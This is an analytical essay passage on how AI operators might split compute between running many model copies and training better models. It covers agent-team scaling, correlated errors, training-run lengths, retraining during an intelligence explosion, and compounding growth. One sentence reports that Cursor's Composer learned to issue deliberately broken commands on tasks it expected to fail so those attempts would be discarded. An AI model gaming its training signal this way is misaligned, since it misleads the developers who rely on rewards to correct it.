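Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days, and 5% of it must be done in sequence. With 100 copies, the sequential part still takes five days, while the other 95 days of work take 0.95 days. The project takes 5.95 days, so 100 copies are about 17 times as fast as one. A thousand copies would need 5.1 days. No number of copies can finish in less than five days, so the speedup never exceeds a factor of 20. If a fifth of the project is sequential, the limit is a factor of five.

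The sequential share depends on how the steps build on one another. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates teams of agents on projects in which each step can start only when the steps it builds on are complete. In such a project, the longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time. If there are 1,000 equal steps and the longest chain has 50, no team can finish more than 20 times faster than one copy. The simulated projects grow by trial and error, like a search for a better way to train a model, and later steps generally take longer. The longest chain can therefore take up a larger share of the time than its share of the steps.

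Amdahl's law limits the speed of a single project, but not an operator's total output. If all 100 copies work on one project at a time, they finish about 17 projects in 100 days. If they form 20 teams of five, each team takes 24 days per project, and together they finish 83. If each copy works alone, they finish 100, but each customer waits 100 days. An operator with plenty of projects should keep its teams small unless customers will pay for speed.

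Faster copies can shorten the sequential part. By Steinhardt's rule, an operator can trade 125 ordinary copies for one that runs 25 times as fast. That copy would do the five days of sequential work in 0.2 days. If 100 ordinary copies then did the rest, the project would take 1.15 days, which is 87 times as fast as with one ordinary copy. But this works only if the sequential part consists of thinking.

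### The parallel exponent

Real teams also lose effort to duplicated work, misunderstandings and time spent passing on information. Economists often summarise these losses in one number, the parallel exponent $\lambda$, where $n$ copies produce $n^\lambda$ times the output of one. When copies work on separate jobs, $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, 100 copies produce 10 times the output of one, and each doubling of the team adds about 41% to its output.

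This table compares the output of a team, as a multiple of one copy's, under several values of $\lambda$ and under Amdahl's law:

| Copies | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.6$ | $\lambda = 0.7$ | Amdahl's law, 5% in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 4 | 5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 25 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 250 | 630 | 20 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20 |

An exponent of 0.6 and a sequential share of 5% give almost the same result at 100 copies, but their results differ by a factor of 200 at a million copies. Experiments with small teams therefore cannot settle what the huge populations in forecasts could do.

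Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use $\lambda = 0.6$ for AI research. This value is a judgement, as they say they know of no good evidence for it. Their model multiplies $\lambda$ by 0.5 because research also needs experiment compute, which more researchers do not supply. The product is 0.3, and they consider values of the product from 0.15 to 0.6. If the 0.5 factor stayed fixed, that range would put $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 1.2, and a value above one would mean that doubling a team more than doubled its output.

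The model also implies that increasing researchers' thinking speed helps more than adding copies, because a researcher who thinks faster doesn't have to coordinate with anyone new. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The extra copies make progress about 2.8 times as fast ($30^{0.3}$), while the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast ($30^{0.5}$).

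Toby Ord's essay *Swarm scaling*, summarised in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), has since provided some evidence on $\lambda$ from swarms, which are large teams of AI agents. A team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to get the same result. Each member therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time, which implies a $\lambda$ of 0.5. More generally, Ord found that using ten times as many agents was worth only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. This puts $\lambda$ between about 0.5 and 0.7, so the guess of 0.6 looks reasonable for teams of the sizes Ord examined.

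Adding agents to finish a job faster is expensive. If $n$ agents finish a job $n^\lambda$ times as fast, they use $n^{1-\lambda}$ times as many tokens. At $\lambda = 0.5$, 100 agents take a tenth of the time and use ten times the tokens, so a job that costs $100 with one agent costs $1,000. Ord considers speed the most important reason to use a swarm. An operator whose customers are in no hurry would do better to give each agent its own job.

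That advice assumes one agent can keep using extra tokens well. But scores eventually level off as reasoning gets longer, and an agent on a long job can run out of room for its record of the work. A team of agents may then achieve something that one agent could not achieve even with unlimited time.

### How many researchers are useful at once

If $\lambda$ is fixed at any value above zero, adding enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell considers this implausible. His example is a project to make a factory produce robots more quickly or cheaply. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. With a good enough simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once.

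Trammell calls such tools, along with methods for dividing and combining work, parallelisation technology. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current parallelisation technology can use. Adding researchers beyond that limit achieves nothing until the technology improves.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 AI researchers and could usefully employ 10,000. If the number it has grows tenfold each year while the number it can usefully employ only triples, after two years it will have 100,000 researchers and enough useful work for 90,000. A year later, it will have a million researchers and enough useful work for 270,000. From then on, its useful workforce will triple each year, however many more copies it runs.

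What happens once AI does all the research depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, and Trammell describes three cases:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the research effort grows, the ceiling has no effect and the usual forecasts stand.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, though less sharply.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

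Part of the limit comes from experiments that must run one after another. If each round of trial runs takes a week and depends on the results of the last, ten rounds take ten weeks, whether the operator runs one trial in each round or a thousand. More chips allow more trials at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. The operator also couldn't skip the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have too many possible settings to store, let alone test.

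The rest comes from coordination. Researchers have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and move to the most promising work. AI teams may be much better at this than people. Copies start with the same weights and background information, and they can share code and experiment logs directly. They presumably also won't leave to start competing companies. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time rise in the ceiling when AI takes over from human researchers. But if the number of copies keeps growing quickly, it may eventually reach the new ceiling.

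Trammell doesn't estimate where the ceiling is. He thinks that in the past, a shortage of researchers usually held back progress more than a lack of ways to coordinate them, and says hardly anyone has studied the question. To measure the ceiling, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how much larger it could get with better coordination tools.

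Better models may raise the ceiling. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to design teams of agents carefully, much as they build a company. By October 2026, he had concluded in *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) that AI could learn to organise work too. He bases this on observation rather than measurement, but if he is right, an operator that has reached its ceiling can get more from its copies by training a better model.

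### Experiments with agent teams

A fair test of a team gives a single agent as much compute as the whole team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with at most four agents. In the first kind, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated, and the fourth combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents. To match the budgets, they gave the single agent more rounds of reasoning than each team member.

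| Task | Single agent's score | Change with a team, worst to best kind |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse. The structure of the task mattered far more than having a team, which the average doesn't show.

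In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's official filings while another read news about regulation and a third assessed the effect on its operations. A single agent had to do these in turn and tended to search too narrowly. In Minecraft, making an item often took only three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. The teams assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to craft the item. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up the budget.

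Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent scored above about 45%, because there was less left to gain and coordination still took effort. However, one kind of team slightly improved on a single agent's 63% score in office tasks. Their formula picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations they had held back for testing, compared with 20% for random choice, so an operator may be able to predict which jobs would benefit from a team.

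Kim and colleagues matched the total rounds of reasoning, but report that the teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. This extra usage makes the teams' losses look worse and their gains less impressive. Teams with a coordinator, which did best at financial analysis, used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent on average. A single agent with that many tokens might have closed some of the gap.

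The same doubt applies to Anthropic's web research system, in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 sends out helpers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the system did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent in Anthropic's internal tests and used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The comparison with a chat doesn't show how many tokens the single agent used. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude* reports that token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using more tokens, which was possible because each agent had its own context window. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* describes the approach as less effective for work with closely connected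 parts, such as programming.

Programming can still suit a team if someone finds a way to divide the work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (early 2026), Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Each copy claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, so that no other copy would take it. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the copies read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

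While the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, each copy could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge test, so all 16 copies ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. The team achieved no more than one copy would have. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an existing compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. Different copies then found bugs in different files. The model and the number of copies stayed the same, but together the copies now got much more done than one could alone. This method, which a person had to invent, is a good example of what Trammell means by parallelisation technology.

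Carlini did not run one copy alone for comparison. At the team's average pace per copy, one copy would have needed 32 weeks to process as many tokens. But if $\lambda$ was 0.5, the team worked only four times as fast as one copy, which could have finished in eight weeks for a quarter of the money. The experiment also shows the limits of adding copies. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could produce a working compiler but not one that could compile large projects. Near the end, the Opus 4.6 team often broke existing features when it added new ones.

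*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) shows more clearly how token use grows with team size. In the experiment, teams of between one and 32 agents built eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system, with the same model and instructions throughout. The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, and beyond that the total rose faster than the number of agents. Wu and colleagues call this the efficient size, but a low figure per agent does not show that a team works well. If agents divided a fixed amount of work perfectly, the total would stay the same and the figure per agent would keep falling as the team grew.

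One possible reason is that the number of pairs that might need to communicate grows much faster than the number of agents. Eight agents form 28 pairs, while 32 form 496. Wu and colleagues designed a team in which most messages go through a coordinator. The team produced work of similar quality to rival systems using a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

A team can also mix strong and cheap models. An earlier swarm from Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, struggled to build the database program SQLite from its documentation. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes how Cursor returned to the task to test whether it had learned to organise swarms better. *Cursor Agent Swarms* explains that the most capable models plan and divide the work, while faster, cheaper ones carry out the pieces. One such combination cost $1,339. The reasoning is that only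 a few decisions in a large project need the best available model. If so, training a better planner could make many ordinary copies more useful without making them more capable.

Operators already run teams far larger than the ones in these experiments. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) mentions a swarm of about 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on a single problem. Even when such a swarm succeeds, the result alone doesn't show whether 1,000 agents would have been enough.

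### Copies that make the same mistakes

Because copies of a model have identical weights, they can coordinate with little explanation of one another's work, but they are also likely to overlook the same things. Genewein and colleagues note that the specialists in today's AI teams are often one general model with different instructions, so the gains often come from working in parallel rather than from real differences in skill.

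Voting shows how much shared mistakes could matter. Suppose 101 copies vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right about 98% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 60% of the time, the same as a single copy, if they all make the same mistakes.

Most cases lie between these extremes. For numerical estimates, such as forecasts, the loss has an exact formula. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, the average of $n$ estimates is only as accurate as the average of

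$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{1}{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

independent ones. The right-hand side is Amdahl's law, with $\rho$ in place of the sequential share. A correlation of just 5% makes 100 copies worth about 17 independent ones, and no number of copies is worth more than 20. At a correlation of 50%, no number is worth more than two.

Iyengar's results with eight AI judges suggest that models' mistakes can be highly correlated. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. If each judge had accepted half of the wrong answers and their mistakes had been independent, that share would have been about 14%. The judges were separate models, and copies of a single model probably share even more mistakes.

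Copies that divide up a search may duplicate each other's work, or they may all miss the same idea. Duplication is much easier to solve. Suppose 100 copies each choose one of 100 research ideas to test. If they choose at random, they cover about 63 ideas. If half of them choose the same idea and the rest choose at random, they cover about 40. A shared list that assigns a different idea to each copy prevents this duplication, much as Carlini's system of claiming tasks did for separate bugs. But the list cannot include an idea that none of the copies would think of, and adding more copies may not help if they would all miss it too.

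Trammell calls the lack of variety among today's models a severe limitation. He argues that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects the problem to shrink, because artificial networks are far easier to alter than brains. With enough fine-tuning, or with models that keep learning from their own experience, an AI team could eventually think in more varied ways than a human team of the same size. An operator would then have to train several different sets of weights to get the most out of its copies.

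## How soon each use pays for itself

Training several sets of weights takes months, whereas another copy of a finished model can start work within minutes. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports how long popular models took to load from disk and get ready for their first request. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters took about 50 seconds, those with about 70 billion took 160 seconds, and those with more than 400 billion took 300 seconds.

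Loading the weights can be a small part of start-up time. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, found that a model with 7 billion parameters spent only 7 of its 74 seconds loading weights. Most of the rest went on compiling the model into efficient code for the chip, starting other software and working out how much memory was free. Much of this work gives the same result on every server. By sharing those results between servers and doing other steps in advance, they cut the start-up time of six small models from about a minute or more to between 11 and 21 seconds. Slow storage can make start-up much longer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters took 201 seconds to start from a shared network file system, but 11 seconds when the machine's memory still held the weights.

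An operator that rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each pays about $1,700 for the five minutes a very large model takes to start. If it trains a model on them for 100 days, it pays $48 million before it has anything to sell. Finding chips and customers may take much longer than starting the copies, but an operator that trains a new model has to find them too.

### How long training takes

A larger cluster can finish a given training run sooner. GPT-3's training run took two weeks in 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus cluster could do it in under two hours. But developers have mostly used faster clusters to train bigger models. Training runs have also become longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year among 38 leading language models released since 2020.

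This growth should eventually stop, because a competitor can start later with better chips and training methods and still finish first. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer that must finish by a fixed date and wants the most useful training for its money. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate of $g$ a year, a run that lasts $L$ years and ends on that date achieves an amount of training proportional to

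$$L \times e^{-gL}.$$

A longer run gives the chips more time to work, but it also has to start with older chips and methods. The best length is $1/g$. Epoch AI's more recent estimates are that methods improve threefold a year and computation per dollar 1.35-fold, so

$$g = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 \approx 1.4,$$

and the best length is about 8.6 months. An 18-month run ending on the same day would achieve 30% less. If training times keep growing at the same rate, they will reach this limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

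Developers lose little by stopping well short of the limit. By the same formula, a six-month run achieves 94% as much as the best one, and a three-month run achieves 67%. A shorter run also brings in money sooner, which the formula ignores. The limit depends mostly on progress in training methods and would be longer if developers could adopt new methods partway through a run. An operator that rents its chips has more reason to keep the run short, because it can wait for better methods and then rent more chips for less time, if enough are available.

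Testing and release add to the delay. Anthropic decided on 24 February 2026 to start using Mythos Preview inside the company, but did not announce it until 7 April, and then gave access only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. It released a model of the same class to the public, with added safeguards, on 9 June. Extra copies of a model that has already passed its tests can be used immediately.

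### Updating an existing model

Developers can shorten the wait by further training a model they already have instead of starting from scratch. This is one reason they now release models so often. According to the dates in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex eight weeks after GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 four weeks after that and GPT-5.5 another seven weeks later. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 came ten, ten and six weeks apart. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 counted 14 flagship models from the two companies in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days (*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, 2026).

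These intervals don't show how long each model took to develop. A developer with six projects under way could spend six months on each and still release a model every month. Some releases may also involve new pretraining. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 has a later knowledge cutoff than GPT-5 and may have a different base model. An operator that has just rented its chips must wait for a whole project to finish, however often established developers release models.

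Cursor has reported much faster updates. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that it can release new weights for its Composer model every five hours. In that time, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the result. Cursor releases the new version if it shows no significant loss of ability.

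The measured gains were small. In comparisons with users, the updated Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. Fast updates can also teach a model unwanted behaviour. Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because Cursor discarded those attempts instead of penalising them. Cursor's method suits frequent small improvements to a good model, but it's unlikely to replace a long training run when the model lacks a skill altogether.

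### Retraining during rapid progress

Training time could matter much more if AI systems were doing the research. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson estimates how much retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and each improvement speeds up the next.

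Davidson's simulation begins when a developer has just used $10^{29}$ FLOP over 100 days to train an AI that can take over this research. Algorithms are already doubling in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. In the version without retraining, the developer uses all the training compute to look for better algorithms, and each discovery improves the AI immediately. In the version with retraining, the developer splits the compute equally between research and training the AI further. Better algorithms then help only by making the new training more effective, which makes little difference at first because the AI has already had 100 days of training. After 60 days, its total effective training has grown by only 60%.

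The table gives the time until AI ability becomes infinite in the simulation. In reality, progress would reach a limit before then. The first column shows how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of research doubles, so a lower number means faster acceleration.

| Doublings needed | Without retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
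| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Much of the delay comes from dividing the compute. Halving the compute for research would double the time even without retraining, to 10 months in the middle row. With retraining, the process also takes 10 months if the first run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100.

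In Davidson's theoretical analysis, retraining causes a delay of only about 20%. The analysis assumes that software must double in efficiency five times before research goes twice as fast. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the developer must also halve the training time. It can use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute, so it needs 20% more doublings. If one doubling were enough to double the pace of research, the developer would need two, and retraining would cause a much larger delay.

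The two estimates differ mainly because the theory assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time AI takes over the research. In the simulation, AI takes over suddenly, when training still takes 100 days but algorithms are doubling in efficiency every month. The theoretical estimate is therefore more relevant if automation comes gradually, and the simulated one is more relevant if it comes as a surprise.

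Davidson calls the work a rough research note. The theory depends on developers being able to train in half the time with half the compute, and neither estimate of the delay allows for improvements that don't require retraining from scratch. Better serving software, for instance, could let a developer run more copies of its current model while it waits for the next one.

### The smallest useful purchase

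An operator needs very little hardware to start running copies. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 500 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Nvidia's GB200 chips have about 186 gigabytes of memory each, so four could hold the weights plus the records of several hundred short conversations.

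Such a small system would be inefficient unless it ran many copies at once. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation, a rack of 72 chips produces about 109,000 tokens a second when serving 100 users and six times as many when serving 870. A small operator can avoid this problem by buying tokens from a company that serves many customers on the same chips. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, so one copy producing 35 tokens a second costs about 50 cents an hour, plus a charge for the text it reads.

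Training a leading model takes far more. This table applies the European Commission's example efficiency for an H100 to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which are speculative for GPT-5 and Grok 4:

| Model | Training compute | H100s needed for 90 days | Rent at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 1,500 | $6.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 2,500 | $11 million |
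| GPT-5 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 17,000 | $74 million |
| Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | 130,000 | $560 million |

The rent covers only the training that produced the model, and most of a developer's research compute usually goes to experiments. The developer also needs a lot of good data, and a fast network so that the chips can keep combining their updates to the weights. Copies serving separate customers don't have to exchange anything, so they can run on chips in different places. Training on many chips also takes expertise. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's log of training its OPT model on 128 servers, where hardware failures took up so much staff attention that the run never went more than a day or two without stopping.

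A small company with $100,000 could buy 25 billion output tokens from Kimi K2.6, ignoring the charge for input, and start using them the same day. The same money would pay for about 1.5% of the training run for Kimi K2.5, and a model with 1.5% of its training would be of little use.

The company would usually do better to let others pay for pretraining. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months since January 2026. The company can run one of these models and train it further for its own kind of work. Cursor did this on a larger scale. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 is based on Kimi K2.5 and rivals GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at programming for a fraction of the price. A small company wouldn't have billions of tokens of user feedback, but it might have enough practice tasks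 to make further training worthwhile. The approach also depends on other developers continuing to release their weights.

### Earning back the cost of a model

A developer that does train its own model has to recover the cost before a better model replaces it. Epoch AI examined whether OpenAI did so with GPT-5 in an analysis published in January 2026 and revised in March. During GPT-5's four months as the flagship model, from August to December 2025, OpenAI earned about $6 billion in revenue and spent about $4 billion on inference compute, for a gross profit of $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and other running costs used up nearly all of that. OpenAI had also spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before the launch. Even without those running costs, it would have needed ten months at the same rate to earn back the R&D spending.

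Epoch AI acknowledges that there's no precise way to assign R&D costs to one model. Some of the $5 billion probably helped develop later models, and GPT-5 benefited from earlier work on o1 and o3. The profit is just as hard to assign because it came from all of OpenAI's products. To judge whether GPT-5 was worth training, we would need to know how much OpenAI would have earned without it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably surpassed GPT-5's base model within three months, so OpenAI might have lost many customers if it had sold only its older models.

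OpenAI could instead have spent the $5 billion on running more copies. At the same ratio of revenue to inference cost, those copies would have brought in $7.5 billion, for a gross profit of $2.5 billion. This assumes enough customers would have paid for the extra work. Between 40% and 50% of OpenAI's inference compute served free users, so running more copies would not necessarily have raised revenue.

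The time available to recover the cost is often less than four months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead in Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Customers switch quickly too. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI models have a half-life of about six weeks in data from the web-hosting company Vercel.

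If a model's use halves every six weeks, its total lifetime use equals 8.7 weeks at the starting level. In the earlier example, a $50 million training run that raised output by 20% for a year was cheaper than adding copies if the operator had more than about 143,000 copies. If the benefit halved every six weeks, the operator would need about 860,000 copies.

However, the benefit of training can outlast the model, because a developer that builds the next version from the same weights keeps much of what the earlier training achieved. Vercel's customers are also mostly software developers, who can change models easily, and people with a chatbot subscription probably switch less often. Copies of an old model lose customers just as fast, but the operator can load different weights onto the same chips within minutes, whereas it can't recover the money it spent on training.

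### Prices and demand

Extra copies pay for themselves quickly only if the operator can sell their work at a good price. Suppose an operator's copies do $100 million of work a year and cost $60 million to run. The operator doubles the number of copies, but has to cut its price by 20% to find enough customers. Revenue rises to $160 million and costs rise to $120 million, so profit is still $40 million.

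Competitors can also push the price down. 新智元 reported that on 22 September 2026, OpenAI halved its prices with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 at 40% less than its predecessor. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the programming and agent jobs behind Anthropic's rapid growth. An operator that only adds copies of an ageing model will probably have to keep lowering its price.

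Growing demand can offset this. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while token use was growing about tenfold. If demand at current prices also grew tenfold, it would nearly triple relative to supply in a year. Epoch AI expected tokens from large models to become more expensive, and noted that Anthropic had already lowered customers' usage limits at peak times. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

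The gap between those growth rates probably overstates the shortage. People can't use more tokens than the chips produce, so use can't outgrow capacity for long unless operators switch to smaller models or run models more efficiently. Some of the new use also came from lower prices and better models, so demand at a constant price may have grown more slowly than use did.

A shortage would probably affect long agent jobs first. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025, the world's newest Nvidia chips could run Kimi K2.6 at 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but at only 500 million if each had 128,000. If every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

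A shortage helps an operator that already owns its chips or has rented them at a fixed price, because it can charge more for the same copies. An operator that needs to rent more chips may have to pass most of the extra income on to their owners. Training also becomes more expensive, because every chip it uses could be serving paying customers now. But a successful run may be worth more. If the new model does the same work with half the compute, the operator can serve twice as many customers on the same chips.

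## Which use makes growth compound faster

In the resource loop, extra copies are ahead at first because they start earning immediately. Training raises what every chip earns afterwards, so it may catch up. Whether and when it does depends on how strongly output responds to each kind of compute.

### Why doubling both more than doubles output

In *Train Once, Deploy Many*, Epoch AI derives a formula for output from two assumptions. Let $T$ be the compute that trained a model, $I$ the compute that runs it, and $f(T, I)$ the amount of work it does. The first assumption is that with the same weights, twice the inference compute does twice the work. The second is that the exchange rate $c$ is the same at every split, so an operator can divide $T$ by any factor $x$, multiply $I$ by $x^c$ and get the same output:

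$$f(T, I) = f\left(\frac{T}{x},\; I x^c\right).$$

Setting $x$ equal to $T$ leaves one unit of training compute on the right-hand side:

$$f(T, I) = f(1,\; I\,T^c).$$

By the first assumption, a model with one unit of training produces output in proportion to the inference compute it gets. With a suitable unit of output,

$$f(T, I) = I \times T^c.$$

Doubling inference compute doubles output. If $c$ is one, doubling training compute doubles it too, because each copy does twice as much with the compute it uses. An operator that doubles both uses twice the compute and gets four times the output. For other values of $c$, doubling both raises output by a factor of $2^{1+c}$. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Human economies get something similar from research, since a larger population can do more work and make more discoveries.

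The formula also agrees with the earlier rule for dividing a fixed budget, which gives training a share of $c/(c+1)$.

The second assumption can't hold everywhere, because training and inference can replace each other only over a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that the result still holds if they can do so whenever the ratio of $T$ to $I$ lies between two fixed limits. An operator that expands both together can stay within those limits. Even then, the returns must eventually stop increasing, because each doubling lowers the compute needed for a given piece of work, and no model can produce a token with less than about one operation.

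Nobody has measured this function for paid work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) leaves open what a joint law for training and inference would look like and how much an actor would earn by using growing inference compute on more tasks. The formula is therefore most useful for finding out which assumptions the comparison depends on.

### The loop

Suppose an operator owns $K$ chips, uses a share $q$ of them for training and runs copies on the rest. It spends everything the copies earn on more chips, and the chips never wear out. Then

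$$\frac{dK}{dt} = (1-q)\,K\,T^c, \qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = qK.$$

The first equation gives the rate at which the copies earn new chips. The second adds each period's training to the model's earlier training.

With $q = 0$, $T$ never changes, so the number of chips grows exponentially, by the same percentage in every period. If the operator also trains, $T$ rises and each chip pays for new chips faster. Each time $K$ and $T$ both double, the growth rate of $K$ is multiplied by $2^c$.

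Take $c = 1$, with $K$ and $T$ both starting at 1. An operator that only runs copies has $K = e^t$. For one that divides its chips equally, dividing the first equation by the second gives $dK/dT = T$, and therefore

$$K = \frac{T^2+1}{2}.$$

Putting this into the second equation gives $dT/dt = (T^2+1)/4$, whose solution is

$$T = \tan\left(\frac{\pi}{4}+\frac{t}{4}\right).$$

| Time | Chips, copies only | Chips, even split | Training compute, even split |
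|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| 2.5 | 12 | 20 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 20 | 400 | 28 |

The operator using copies has more chips until about $t = 2.2$, when both operators have about nine times as many as they started with. After that, the operator with the even split has a growing lead, and its number of chips becomes infinite at $t = \pi$.

Whether an operator trains at all matters more than the exact share of chips it puts into training. An operator that puts only a tenth of its chips into training never falls more than about 4% behind one that only runs copies, and it overtakes at about $t = 1.4$. Its number of chips becomes infinite at $t = 3.5$. The best fixed share is a third, which reaches infinity at $t = 3$, while a share of 90% takes until $t = 6.5$. The best share is below half because running copies also earns the operator more chips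 for later training.

One unit of time is how long a chip initially takes to earn its own price. If that is a year, starting with $K = T = 1$ means the original model took as much compute as all the operator's chips deliver in a year. This assumption doesn't fit a small company using somebody else's model.

No real system would diverge. The equations assume that training can raise a chip's output without limit or delay, and that chip makers can fill any order without raising prices. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, drops all of these assumptions except the absence of delay. Its hardware and software stop improving as they approach physical limits, and the cost of new computing capacity rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion. It also limits usable computation to $2 \times 10^{38}$ FLOP a year, because chips give off heat. The simple loop is useful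 only for the period before such limits matter.

### Weaker returns and falling prices

Copies that share a project get in one another's way. With the parallel exponent $\lambda$, output becomes $I^\lambda \times T^c$. An operator that only runs copies then has

$$K = \bigl(1+(1-\lambda)t\bigr)^{1/(1-\lambda)}$$

for any $\lambda$ below one. This is slower than exponential growth. At $\lambda = 0.6$, it has 7 times as many chips at $t = 3$ and 56 times as many at $t = 10$, when exponential growth would have reached 22,000.

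If the operator also trains, $K$ and $T$ rise together. When both grow by some factor, output grows by that factor to the power $\lambda + c$, and output per chip by the same factor to the power $\lambda + c - 1$. Growth therefore accelerates only if

$$\lambda + c > 1.$$

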